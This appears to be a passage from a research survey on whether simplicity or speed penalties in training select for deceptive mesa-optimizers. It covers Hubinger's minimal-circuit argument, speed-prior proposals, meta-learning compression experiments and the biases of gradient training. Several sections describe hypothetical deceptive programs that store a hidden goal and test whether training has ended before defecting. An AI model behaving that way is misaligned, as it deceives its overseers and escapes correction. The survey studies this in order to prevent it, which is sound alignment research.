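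The proof shows only that one can replace a set of tasks with a single task without changing the minimal circuit. It doesn't show that learning ever needs the fewest gates, or that the learned policy is ever deceptive. A commenter observed that the proof uses neither the assumption about learning nor any property of deception, so the same steps would work for any other behaviour. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that the account of learning makes its assumptions plausible.

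If those assumptions hold, Christiano's method of cutting out unnecessary reasoning fails. The circuit builds the deceptive model from the examples while it runs, so no fixed group of gates contains the question "Should I predict well?". However, Hubinger defines deceptive behaviour broadly, as a harmful failure to generalise, so the result does not depend on the model scheming.

### Would the fastest program learn at all?

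In a comment on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the fastest program would contain a learning procedure. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good policy directly. A search over all circuits doesn't have that limitation, so it could find a circuit that identifies the task and executes a built-in policy. If a minimal circuit should drop deceptive reasoning because it drops all unnecessary work, it should also drop learning and keep only the result.

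Hubinger replied that every entry in a table adds to a circuit's size, including entries the circuit does not need for the current input. With enough tasks, the table becomes larger than a learning procedure. Suppose each task supplies 100 images with yes-or-no labels. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label them, so a table with just one gate per labelling would need about 10^30 gates. Hubinger's own example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are so many such functions that a method like gradient descent should need a smaller circuit than any table.

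Shah accepted that a table would lose in such cases, but expected the winner to be a combination of good heuristics that solve the problem directly. Large task sets don't exclude this possibility. A circuit could give each new image the label of the most similar example, which handles all 10^30 labellings without searching through models. The compression argument has the same gap, since a large number of mazes rules out lookup tables but not dead-end filling.

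### An exchange rate between bits and steps

Some penalties fall between these extremes and count both program length and running time. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), an anonymous essay, compares three programs that plan. An honest program stores a good approximation of the designers' objective and pursues it. A fast deceptive program stores the same approximation, another goal, and a test for whether training has ended. A simple deceptive program stores only a very simple goal, so each time it has to work out both that it should do what the designers want and what they want.

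The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it scores worse under any weighting of length and running time. The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower, so the result depends on how heavily running time is penalized. The essay argues that storing a fact usually adds a smaller penalty than rediscovering it, since rediscovery means considering other candidates, but it presents this as an intuition.

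Under Kt, the opposite can easily be true. Suppose the deceptive program's simple goal saves 50 bits and its additional reasoning adds 1,000 steps to a running time of a million. The extra time adds only log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits, to the penalty, so the deceptive program scores much better than the honest one. If each step instead adds a tenth of a bit, the extra time adds 100 bits and the honest program scores better. A penalty proportional to time can therefore exclude scheming where a logarithmic one does not, but it also favours tables and other fast shortcuts more strongly.

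Carlsmith estimated the computation and parameters involved for a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to scheme takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. By the earlier estimate, a more complicated goal takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the extra running time probably outweighs the saving in simplicity, though both may be too small to affect training.

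This comparison treats a percentage of computation as equivalent to the same percentage of parameters. Kt would reverse the result, because a 0.1% increase in time adds far less than one bit to the penalty. Carlsmith's figures also assume that the reasoning delays other work. A network that did the reasoning in parallel, or stored the conclusion, would lose less time.

### Limits on the average and the maximum

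The anonymous essay proposes applying a time penalty by giving a network very few passes over each problem and adding more only until it performs well. If a deceptive program needs extra time to work out what to do, the honest one should succeed first. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* argues that this is unlikely to work on varied tasks. Each increase would have to be small enough to allow the honest program but not the deceptive one, and the repeated training might take too much compute.

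Limiting the maximum time also allows unnecessary reasoning on easy problems. In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), Paul Colognese therefore recommends penalizing average time. Suppose 99 mazes need 1,000 steps each and one needs a million. An efficient solver averages 10,990 steps. A program that spent a million steps on every maze would have the same maximum, but its average would be about 91 times as high.

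Colognese suggests adding output layers partway through a network and penalising late answers. An already deceptive program might withhold an essential detail in the early layers to gain more time. Memory that persists between problems weakens any such penalty, because a program can work out a deceptive plan once and reuse it. A time penalty also does not ensure that the stored objective is the right one. According to the anonymous essay, the honest program may have learned the simplest objective that fits the training cases, which could still be a shortcut.

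### Carrying the guarantee into inner searches

Even a well-chosen penalty applies only to the program that the outer search selects. If that program runs its own search, that inner search may use a different penalty. Hubinger calls this the problem of forwarding the guarantee. An ideal penalty would be a fixed point, meaning that the best search procedure under that penalty would apply the same penalty to its own candidates.

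Length penalties have this problem too. James Lucassen, who worked on it with Hubinger, pointed out that the simplest way to search through programs is to run them in parallel, since trying them one at a time requires knowing which never halt. A parallel search tends to find fast programs, so penalizing length in the outer search may produce an inner search that favours speed. Lucassen modelled inner searches as variants of this procedure. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reports that small changes in the penalty could cause sudden jumps in what these searches found, and that he could not identify a fixed point.

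Lucassen also tried restricting circuits to trees, in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. The parts of such a circuit cannot share work, so if one part were larger than necessary for its own task, the whole circuit would be too. The guarantee therefore appears to carry over, but the circuit has to recompute each intermediate result every time it is used. If each stage of a calculation uses the previous stage twice, 31 stages require about a billion copies of the first. Lucassen suspected that this would leave circuits with little or no ability to generalise.

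*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* proposes penalizing only the running time of the last program an inner search tries, the one that supplies the answer. To measure that time, the training process would retrain copies of the network under different time limits to find when the inner search rejected the previous candidate. If the last program took a million steps, each evaluation of the penalty could require about 21 additional training runs. The method also assumes that the inner search tries its candidates one after another, so it would fail on a search that interleaves them, as Levin search does.

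According to the same essay, "fastest" depends on the machine, much as "shortest" depends on the language. Checking whether a string of n digits consists of some zeros followed by equally many ones takes time proportional to n log n on a one-tape Turing machine, but only to n on a two-tape machine. Finding minimal circuits is also believed to be very hard. If a procedure could always determine the size of the smallest circuit in polynomial time, private-key cryptography would be impossible. A practical search would therefore probably return circuits that are small but not necessarily minimal, and a proof about minimal circuits would not cover them.

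Christiano later called Hubinger's reduction a reasonably convincing reason to think that minimal circuits can produce deceptive models. He then asked whether the search for small circuits is ever the cause, or whether the cause is always some other search inside the circuit. If the outer search is safe, an evaluator who understands why could prefer answers from models found in the same way, which would reward the selected program for searching safely too. Christiano was unsure whether penalizing computation could work at every level like this, but he did not consider Hubinger's counterexample a reason to abandon the approach.

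## Meta-learning experiments that limit the size of the learner

Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits assumed that the smallest circuit for many tasks might learn each task from examples instead of storing the answers. Meta-learning can test this assumption. An outer training process adjusts a system over many tasks so that it can learn new ones from little data. The system keeps the same meta-parameters across tasks and works out the rest from the current task's examples.

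Storing a solution for each task takes more bits as tasks are added, while a learning procedure stays the same length. With enough tasks, a length penalty on the meta-parameters should therefore favour learning over storage, just as a length penalty favoured the path-finder over a table of routes once there were enough mazes. Testing on new tasks shows which the search selected, because stored solutions to old tasks don't help with new ones.

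### Systems that memorise their training tasks

A meta-learner can do well in training without learning to learn. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, give the example of judging an object's angle from an image. Each task concerns one object, and the system has to state the angle relative to that object's reference position, which it can work out from a few images with known angles. But if the training tasks involve only 50 objects, a network can learn to recognise all 50, remember their reference positions and ignore the images with known angles.

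Storing 50 reference positions to the nearest degree takes 50 × log₂ 360, or about 425 bits, and the network must also store enough to tell the objects apart. A network that stores all this is in effect a lookup table for tasks. It generalises to new images of the 50 objects and fails only on new objects, so a test on new images of the same 50 would not reveal the problem.

Yin and colleagues define memorisation as complete when

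I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0,

where ŷ is the system's answer, D the task's examples, x the new input and θ the meta-parameters. The left side is the mutual information between the answer and the examples. If it is zero, the examples have no influence on the answer.

The usual remedy is to design the tasks so that no fixed set of answers can solve them all. In image classification, researchers often number the classes at random in every task. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to number 20 classes, so the system has to learn the numbering from the examples. Yin and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible. A system that recommends medicines from a patient's symptoms and medical history could memorise the patients in its training data and ignore the history. Shuffling the prescriptions can't prevent this, because the right prescription depends on the symptoms.

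### Penalising what the system knows in advance

Yin and colleagues instead penalised the information in the meta-parameters. In their method, each penalised weight has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ in place of an exact value. Training minimises

prediction loss + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

where the sum covers the penalised weights and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum measures how far the weights' distributions are from a standard normal distribution, and it can serve as a description length because a weight takes more bits to specify if the system needs it more precisely. A weight that keeps the standard normal distribution adds nothing. A weight with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4.2 to the sum, which is equivalent to 6.1 bits.

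The penalty covers only meta-parameters that the system does not use to adapt to a task's examples. It therefore limits how much information about a task the system can store in advance, but not how elaborately it can process the examples.

The researchers tried the penalty on two meta-learners. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) finds starting weights that a few gradient steps on a task's examples can turn into a good network for that task. A conditional neural process (CNP) condenses the examples into a summary and uses it to make predictions.

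Some of the tests used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and MiniImagenet, a collection of photographs. Each class had the same numeric label in every task, so a model could memorise the labels. The table shows MAML's accuracy on tasks with new classes.

| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example of each | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples of each | 50.7% | 94.1% |
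| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 1 example of each | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 5 examples of each | 41.6% | 53.8% |

With one example of each new Omniglot character, MAML without the penalty scored close to the 5% expected from guessing, so it had learned almost nothing it could use on them. On the training tasks, it was already accurate before adapting to the examples. With the penalty, its accuracy stayed near chance until it adapted, which is strong evidence that the penalty worked by preventing memorisation.

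A simple baseline makes the gains on MiniImagenet less impressive. It gives each image the label of the most similar example, and it scored 41.1% and 51.0%, only about three percentage points below MAML with the penalty.

### Which weights to penalise, and how much

On the angle-judging task, the penalty reduced MAML's mean squared error on new objects from 5.39 to 2.26 and the CNP's from 8.48 to 2.89. Yin and colleagues also tried two standard penalties on all the CNP's weights. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, reduced the error only to 6.86. Bayes by Backprop, which also represents weights as distributions and penalises the information in them, reduced it to 7.73.

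The choice of which weights to penalise therefore mattered more than the general form of the penalty. This is probably because a penalty on every weight discourages both processing the examples and memorising the tasks, so it does little to favour one over the other. The same problem could arise in a program search that penalises a program's total length without separating stored answers from the code that learns.

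The results also depended on β, the strength of the penalty. When β was very small, both systems memorised the training tasks. When it was very large, their weights held too little information to do the task at all. Error on new objects was lowest at intermediate values. Yin and colleagues chose β by testing on separate validation tasks. They could not have used training error instead, because the systems that memorised had lower training error than those that used the examples.

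They also tried limiting the information that the network passes on about each new input, instead of the information in its weights. This sometimes failed. They attribute the failures to the network working out the answer from memory first and then passing on only the answer, which takes few bits. The weights that produce the answer still contain a lot of information, so the network can't avoid a penalty on the weights this way.

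A PAC-Bayes bound that covers new tasks as well as new cases gives the penalty some theoretical support. With n training tasks and K test cases in each, the error on new tasks exceeds the average error in training by at most

(√(1/(2(K − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1)))) × √(KL + ln(n(K + 1)/δ)),

where KL is the sum in the penalty. Less information in the weights makes the bound tighter, but it remains loose. With 1,000 tasks, 20 test cases in each and δ = 0.01, it allows a gap of 70 percentage points even if the weights contain no information. The bound therefore can't explain why the penalised systems did so well.

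### Fewer learning rules than connections

MAML learns from a task's examples by gradient training, which its designers supplied and the penalty does not cover. Yin and colleagues' experiments show that a penalty can make a system use a learning method it already has, but they do not show that a penalty can make the system find a new one. Other researchers search for the learning rule itself and restrict its size.

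The genome inspired these experiments. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the human genome holds about 10^9 bits, whereas listing the connections in the cortex would take at least 10^15. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a complete list. According to the genomic bottleneck hypothesis, the genome's limited capacity also helps animals generalise, because it leaves no room for details that matter only in particular circumstances.

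Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved learning rules for a simulated racing car and a four-legged robot. The network that controls the car or robot starts each episode with random weights. At every step, each weight w changes by

Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D),

where x and y are the activities of the two neurons that the connection joins. Rules of this kind are known as Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Each connection had its own values of η, A, B, C and D, so the rules took five times as many numbers as the weights they adjusted.

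Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, suspected that such specific rules were storing behaviour for each connection instead of providing a general way to learn. To check this, they made connections share rules, trained the networks on four versions of a task and tested them on a fifth. The robot, for example, trained with its normal body, with damage to either front leg and with longer back legs, and then had to walk with longer front legs.

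The shared rules failed even in training, so the experiment could not show whether they would have generalised better. With a rule for each connection, the robot's average distance with its normal body was 928, but with shared rules it never exceeded 3. In car racing, the average on the standard track was 674 with separate rules and 6 with shared ones. A different optimiser raised the robot's distance with shared rules to 555, still well below 928.

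The difficulty probably lay in the search, which had to choose the rules and assign them to connections at the same time. It is hard to improve either without the other. The assignment also required many extra parameters. Giving each of the 12,288 connections its own rule takes 61,440 numbers. Sharing 96 rules among them reduces the rules to 480 numbers, but Palm and colleagues' method also needs a score for every pairing of a connection with a rule, which adds almost 1.2 million. They state that they were limiting the number of rules, not the number of parameters or bits.

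Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, avoided this problem by starting with a rule for each connection. They periodically merged similar rules and trained the remaining ones further, reducing 12,288 rules to 384. The resulting robots were more robust when tested with 30 unfamiliar bodies. Networks with fixed weights still did better with the original body.

The number of parameters fell from 61,440 to 1,920, a factor of 32, but this count excludes the record of which rule each connection uses. Naming one of 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits, so the record takes about 105,000 bits for all the connections. With the record included, and at 32 bits per parameter, the description length falls from about 1.97 million bits to 167,000, a factor of about 12. This still large reduction supports the hypothesis that a smaller set of rules can generalise better. Together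 with Palm and colleagues' failure, it also suggests that a search may reach a short learner more easily by starting from a long one.

### Learning to find the way in random mazes

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, shortened the rules without having to assign them. They gave numbers to the neurons instead of the connections. A connection's value of A, for example, is the product of one number from the sending neuron and one from the receiving neuron. Between two layers of 64 neurons, the decomposed rules take 4 × (64 + 64) = 512 numbers, compared with 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 for separate values of A, B, C and D for every connection.

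The tests used random mazes of up to 21 by 21 squares. The agents saw only the 3 by 3 block of squares around them, unlike the path-finder, which received a map of the maze. They had eight attempts at each maze, so they could use what they learned in early attempts to find the exit faster in later ones.

An agent with about 1,300 meta-parameters did better in the larger mazes than an LSTM with over 20,000. The LSTM, a recurrent network, stores what it learns about a maze in its changing activity instead of its connections. It did slightly better than the smaller agent in the smallest mazes, which were 9 by 9 squares.

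This result does not show that the smaller agent did better because it was smaller, since the variety of mazes already prevented both agents from storing the routes in a lookup table. The agents trained on at least 180,000 mazes, with 12 new ones in each of at least 15,000 generations. At 32 bits per number, the smaller agent's meta-parameters hold about 43,000 bits and the LSTM's about 640,000, so even the LSTM had fewer than 4 bits per maze.

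The agents also differed in how much they could remember about the current maze. The agent with decomposed rules could change more than 5,000 values as it learned, far more than the LSTM could. Its advantage grew with the size of the maze, and it kept improving over several attempts, while the LSTM soon levelled off. One would expect this pattern if memory was the LSTM's main limitation.

Comparisons between agents of the same type show the effect of size more clearly. Larger LSTMs generally did better than smaller ones. Among networks of 64 neurons with changing connections, the decomposed rules did better than separate rules for each connection, which took about 20,000 meta-parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that so many meta-parameters are harder to evolve, or that the larger set of rules overfits the training mazes. But when they reduced the agent with decomposed rules from about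 1,300 meta-parameters to 707, its performance fell sharply. A version with separate rules also got much worse when they cut it from 2,119 to 809.

A simplified version of Pedersen and Risi's method, which merged the rules once instead of gradually, worked reasonably well, but not as well as decomposed rules of about the same size in mazes of 9 by 9 and 15 by 15 squares. The form of a short description can therefore matter as much as its length.

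### Small networks that generate large ones

Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network's starting weights instead of its learning rule. They trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. Its input is a pair of binary labels that identify two neurons, and its output is the strength of the connection between them. In theory, their method minimises

E + γH,

where E is the larger network's error before any further training and H is the amount of information in the small network. In practice, they fixed the size of the small network and minimised E, which amounts to a cap on length.

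A generator with 1,973 parameters produced a network with 636,010 parameters for recognising handwritten digits. Without further training, this network classified 94% of new digits correctly, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained network. A network produced by a 613-parameter generator classified 79% correctly. These results show that a good digit recogniser can have a short description, but not that it has learned how to learn. When Shuvaev and colleagues then trained the generated network to recognise clothing, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights.

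Their results with colour photographs were mixed. A network of about 1.4 million weights, compressed 92-fold, started with 76% accuracy but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy. When the researchers moved it to images of house numbers, it learned as quickly as an uncompressed network that had trained on the same photographs. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed one. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers evidently contained features that suited both kinds of image, while the last layers were specific to the photographs.

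Compression also seemed to remove a shortcut. A simulated cheetah was rewarded for moving forward quickly, and ordinary training often led it to tumble on its head or slide on its back. Sliding often earned as much reward as running, so reward alone could not reliably exclude it. Networks from a generator 4.9 times smaller ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster. However, training through a generator changes more than the size of the description, so the smaller size may not be the only reason for these differences.

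In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network, the generator, to produce the connections between repeated modules of a recurrent network. In one task, the recurrent network reported whether the last n digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, for every n from 2 to some maximum. Raising the maximum by one required another module. With a maximum of 40 and modules of 80 neurons, direct training has to set about 243,000 weights between modules. A generator with three layers of 16 neurons produced these weights from far fewer parameters, and its size hardly grew with the maximum.

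The generated connections were similar from one module to the next, with average correlations between 0.67 and 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. In small modules, the generated networks were more accurate than the directly trained ones after the researchers added random noise to these connections. But both kinds of network received the same absolute amount of noise even though their weights differed in scale, so the difference in accuracy may partly come from the size of the weights. The researchers did not test whether the generator could help the network learn an unfamiliar task.

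### Evolving a short optimiser

Another kind of meta-learning produces a training algorithm for neural networks. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for one written as code. They expected program length to help them identify simpler algorithms, which they thought would often generalise better.

Chen and colleagues' search started from AdamW, a standard training algorithm, and evolved programs built from 45 mathematical functions. To limit computation, it tested programs on small training tasks that took up to 20 minutes on one chip. It scored each program by how well the resulting network performed, with no penalty for program length. The researchers allowed statements with no effect because a later mutation could make them useful. By the end of the search, about 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect.

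Many programs became too specialised in the small tasks. The researchers checked them on tasks about 500 times larger. In one run, performance on the larger tasks began to decline after 15% of the search, although the search score kept rising. In another run, the decline began after about 90%, and the resulting program was better. The researchers therefore chose among promising programs by testing them on a series of increasingly large tasks.

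They then simplified the chosen program. Removing the ineffective statements left 12, and the final version, Lion, has six. For example, the longer program divided a number by the square root of its square, which a single call to a sign function can replace. Lion keeps a running average of past gradients and uses only the sign of each component in its updates. Every weight therefore changes by the same amount, apart from a separate term that shrinks large weights.

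Image classifiers trained with Lion were up to 2% more accurate than those trained with its competitors, and Lion needed up to five times less computation on one large dataset. On some large language and image-text datasets, its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant. Lion shows that a very short learning rule can work on much larger tasks than those used in the search. The result is weaker evidence for length penalties, because the researchers selected the program by its performance on larger tasks and shortened it afterwards.

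### Shrinking learned algorithms

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether shorter algorithms transfer better. They took neural networks that served as parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, such as the rule for updating an agent's weights, and trained new networks to imitate them. Some of the new networks were the same size as the originals, and others had layers half as wide.

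The smaller copies often did worse than the originals. For OPEN, a learned optimiser with only about 1,000 parameters, halving the layers could lower performance, while a copy of the same size sometimes generalised slightly better. Imitation may therefore have helped more than the reduction in size. By contrast, both copies of LPG, a learned update rule with about 200,000 parameters, performed better on average than the original on new games, and the improvement was clearer for the smaller copy. Goldie and colleagues suggest that LPG's network was large enough to benefit from a constraint. They concluded that copying at the same size is usually better, because shrinking the network risked larger losses for smaller gains.

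Goldie and colleagues also used a program search called PySR to replace some of the networks with mathematical formulas. The formulas seldom transferred better. For one learned policy-update rule, the formulas did about as well as the other copies, but when there were more inputs the search often returned simple, almost constant formulas that failed. They found little support for the suggestion by Lion's developers that symbolic algorithms should generalise better.

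PySR can choose a formula by weighing accuracy against complexity. Goldie and colleagues consistently got better results by choosing the formula that imitated the network most closely, regardless of its complexity. This agrees with the theory of two-part codes, because the network could supply as many noise-free examples as they wanted. With enough examples, even a small error adds more bits to the encoded data than a longer formula adds to the model. Their result is therefore evidence against a particular trade-off between accuracy and complexity, not against description length in general.

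Another method was to ask a language model to propose algorithms, starting from one that people had designed. Its proposals often transferred well when the inputs were few and easy to understand. They were short and readable, but they stayed close to algorithms known to work in many settings, so their success is not clear evidence that being short helped. Goldie and colleagues ran the meta-training only once for each algorithm because of its cost, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

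### Learning from simple or complex languages

A designer might also try to teach a network to prefer simple rules by choosing its training tasks. McCoy and Griffiths reported that a network could acquire such a preference by meta-learning from mostly simple artificial languages. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested this explanation in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* by varying how simple the languages were.

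Researchers created 5,000 languages whose grammars had description lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100 bits. Some networks trained mostly on languages with short grammars and others mostly on languages with long ones. All of them then learned new languages from a small number of strings. There was no clear difference between the two groups, though the networks that had seen mostly simple languages should have done better if the training had taught a preference for simplicity. Both groups learned much better than networks without meta-training.

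Networks trained on a single language did at least as well if that language required a useful mechanism. One such language consists of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, which a network can recognise by counting. Training on languages that require no counting or similar memory helped little. Goodale and colleagues concluded that meta-learning had given the networks reusable mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general preference for short descriptions.

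To check this, they repeated the experiment with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which earlier work had found unable to count in the same way. The GRUs gained nothing from the meta-training. The researchers did not look for counters inside the LSTMs, so the evidence for the mechanism is indirect. The range of languages was also limited, since the "complex" grammars took at most 100 bits.

The experiment varied the description length of the training tasks, not of the learner, so it does not test a length penalty. But it offers another explanation for why a meta-learner generalises from few examples. The learner may have acquired an operation that makes the right rule easy to learn, much as adding a routine to a programming language makes some programs shorter.

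### Missing tests for goals

None of these studies tested whether a learner had a goal, and most did not look for internal search. Wang and colleagues came closest when they plotted how their agents' connections changed during the eight attempts at a maze. The connections drifted in directions that depended on the maze, which suggests that they stored information about it, but the plots do not show whether the agents compared possible routes. Hamidi and colleagues left their networks' internal workings to future research.

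The tasks would also have made goals hard to detect. Palm and colleagues note that their networks never observe the reward during an episode, so all of the training and test tasks had to have the same reward function. A network that pursued forward movement as an objective could therefore behave the same way as one that had only learned a good gait.

Wang and colleagues' agents do observe their reward after each step, so a better test would be possible. After an agent had learned a maze, a researcher could move the reward from the exit to a different square. An agent that kept returning to the exit would probably be following a learned route. One that started exploring again might be pursuing reward, or it might have learned a simple habit of exploring whenever rewards stop. To tell these apart, researchers would need to vary the reward in ways that the habit could not handle, or examine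 the network for a representation of the objective.

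## Whether gradient training selects short programs, and what is found inside trained networks

Ordinary gradient training does not deliberately limit the size of the learner, as many of the meta-learning experiments did. It adjusts a fixed number of weights to reduce error, so a network with a million weights still has a million after training, whether it has learned a one-line rule or a long table. If gradient training favours short programs, it must do so indirectly, by favouring another property that tends to accompany a short description. The main candidates are small weights, smooth functions and large regions of the space of possible weights.

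### What gradient training favours

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Its only training case has the inputs 3 and 4 and the output 12, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent always changes them in the ratio 3 to 4, because each weight's gradient is proportional to its input. It ends at 1.44 and 1.92, which have the smallest sum of squares of any pair that fits, 5.76. The weights 0 and 3 also fit and have a shorter description, but their sum of squares is 9. The two pairs give different outputs on new cases such as the inputs 0 and 1, where the first pair gives 1.92 and the second gives 3.

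In the discussion of *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argues that large networks generalise because gradient descent finds functions with a low norm (roughly, those that need only small weights), not those with a short description.

Smoothness also differs from shortness. A function is smooth if a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. A curve that moves up or down by 0.01 at each of 10,000 steps, with a coin toss deciding each direction, is smooth in this sense but takes about 10,000 bits to describe. A wave that jumps between −1,000 and 1,000 at every whole number is far from smooth, but one line of code can draw it.

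The argument from large regions comes closer to a length penalty. Training starts from random weights, so it is more likely to reach a function that many settings of the weights compute. Suppose a network has 100 weights of one bit each. If a function depends on only 60 of them, the other 40 can take any value, so 2^40 settings compute it. A function that depends on 90 weights has only 2^10 settings. A random setting is therefore 2^30 times as likely to compute the first function as the second, which is the same ratio that a length prior gives for programs of 60 and 90 bits. One commenter on Vendrov's essay argued similarly that simple behaviours fill more of the space, so training tends to find them.

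Vendrov replied with the example of a network that consists of a single square matrix of weights. For almost every random setting of the weights, the shortest description of what the network does is the matrix itself. A matrix with a short description does not necessarily fill more of the space of possible weights. The identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, takes one line of code to write. But if the matrix is 100 by 100 with 8 bits per entry, only one setting in 2^80,000 is the identity, the same fraction as for any particular random matrix. The argument from volume therefore works only for networks in which simple functions leave many weights free.

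### A lean towards simple functions

Some networks seem to favor simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examines networks that take a string of zeros and ones and output yes or no. With seven digits, there are 128 possible strings and 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. The paper treats the share of random weight settings that compute a function as that function's prior probability, and estimates each function's complexity from how well its list of outputs compresses. Combining this prior with the fit to the training data accurately predicted which functions gradient training would find.

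The prior favoured simple functions strongly enough to offset the larger number of complex ones. This requires a strong bias, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a function's probability halved only with every second bit, the functions of 100 bits would together be 2^25, or about 34 million, times as likely as those of 50 bits. A typical random network would then compute a complex function, even though each simple function was more likely than each complex one.

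The bias toward simple functions weakened when the initial weights were large enough for each layer to amplify small differences between inputs. The bias also concerns functions, not the programs that compute them. A rule, a stored table or an internal search could all produce the same list of 128 answers, so the result supports the view that networks generalise because they are biased toward simple functions, but it is not evidence for mesa-optimizers.

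Simplicity can also be measured by sensitivity, which does not always agree with program length. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) found that transformers lean towards functions of low sensitivity, where changing one digit of the input seldom changes the answer. Many functions with short programs have low sensitivity, but parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, does not. Changing any digit changes the answer, even though a program for parity needs only a loop and one bit of memory.

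### A length objective that training failed to minimise

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* used parity to test whether training could find a short program if the objective explicitly rewarded one. The paper first proves that suitable objectives exist for transformers. As the network's time and memory grow, the smallest achievable total code length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant.

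The new objective is differentiable, unlike the penalty Abudy and colleagues used. Like Yin and colleagues' penalty, it measures how far each weight's probability distribution departs from a prior. Here many weights share the prior, a mixture of bell curves that training adjusts along with the weights. A network therefore has a short description if its weights cluster tightly around a few values.

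A bad result could mean that the objective favours the wrong network or that training cannot find the right one. To tell these apart, the researchers built a short solution with ALTA, a compiler that turns a symbolic program into the weights of a transformer. They compared it with networks that started from random weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
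|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit alone | Not applicable | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built with ALTA | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The ALTA solution scores about 2.8 million bits better on the objective and is the only one that works reliably on longer strings. Training from random weights did not come close to it. The network trained on fit alone did no better, which is evidence that gradient training has no general tendency to find the shortest program. However, parity is a hard case for transformers, because its high sensitivity makes it one of the functions they are least likely to learn.

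A simpler experiment suggested one reason for the failure. The researchers trained a two-layer network to copy its input and found that the shared prior had collapsed into a single broad peak. The prior in the hand-built solution had several narrow peaks, so the weights took far fewer bits to encode. A different optimiser or form of prior might avoid this collapse.

The paper also shows that a network's description length depends on whether its layers share weights. If they do, the network can repeat an operation without storing it again, as a program does with a loop. If the network also uses coarse rounding and an input prefix of adjustable length, its description is close in length to the program it runs. If each layer has separate weights, the description grows with the number of layers, however short the program is.

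*Excess description length*, introduced by Donoway and colleagues, measures what a network learns from its data rather than the length of its program. Like regret, it starts with the bits needed to encode the training labels as the network learns, but it subtracts the bits the final network would need to encode the same number of new labels. When the labels are coin tosses, the excess is close to zero because training does not improve predictions of new tosses. Yet with enough passes through the data, a network could store 10,000 tosses, which would add about 10,000 bits to its description. A network can therefore have a low excess description length and still contain a long lookup table.

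### Search within a fixed computing budget

Vendrov's essay argues against internal search on the grounds that gradient training has no length penalty. A human programmer often looks for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, and with unlimited computing time that program is usually some kind of search. Gradient training instead selects the best approximate solution it can find within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

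That budget allows 5 billion operations. Suppose a task requires a plan of 15 moves with four options for each. There are about a billion such plans, and checking them all at 1,000 operations each would take more than 200 times the budget. Heuristics that suggest a good plan directly might need only a small fraction of it. Storing the heuristics doesn't make the network any larger, because it has the same number of weights whether it uses them or not. The compression argument for mesa-optimizers rests on the opposite assumption, that storage is penalized and running time is not.

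One commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics and then use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, but said a network that ran five steps of gradient descent before acting would not be search-like, because the search would contribute only a tiny part of the optimisation. This reply depends on the narrow meaning of search.

Vendrov also allows for exceptions in random mazes and similar tasks, where search may require little or no extra computation, so even a weak preference for simplicity could be enough to select it. Evolution is another exception because of the genomic bottleneck, and Vendrov suggests that future training spread over many computers might face a similar bottleneck if the connections between them are slow. The argument also does not cover control, so a network might still represent the outcome it is meant to produce and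 steer towards it.

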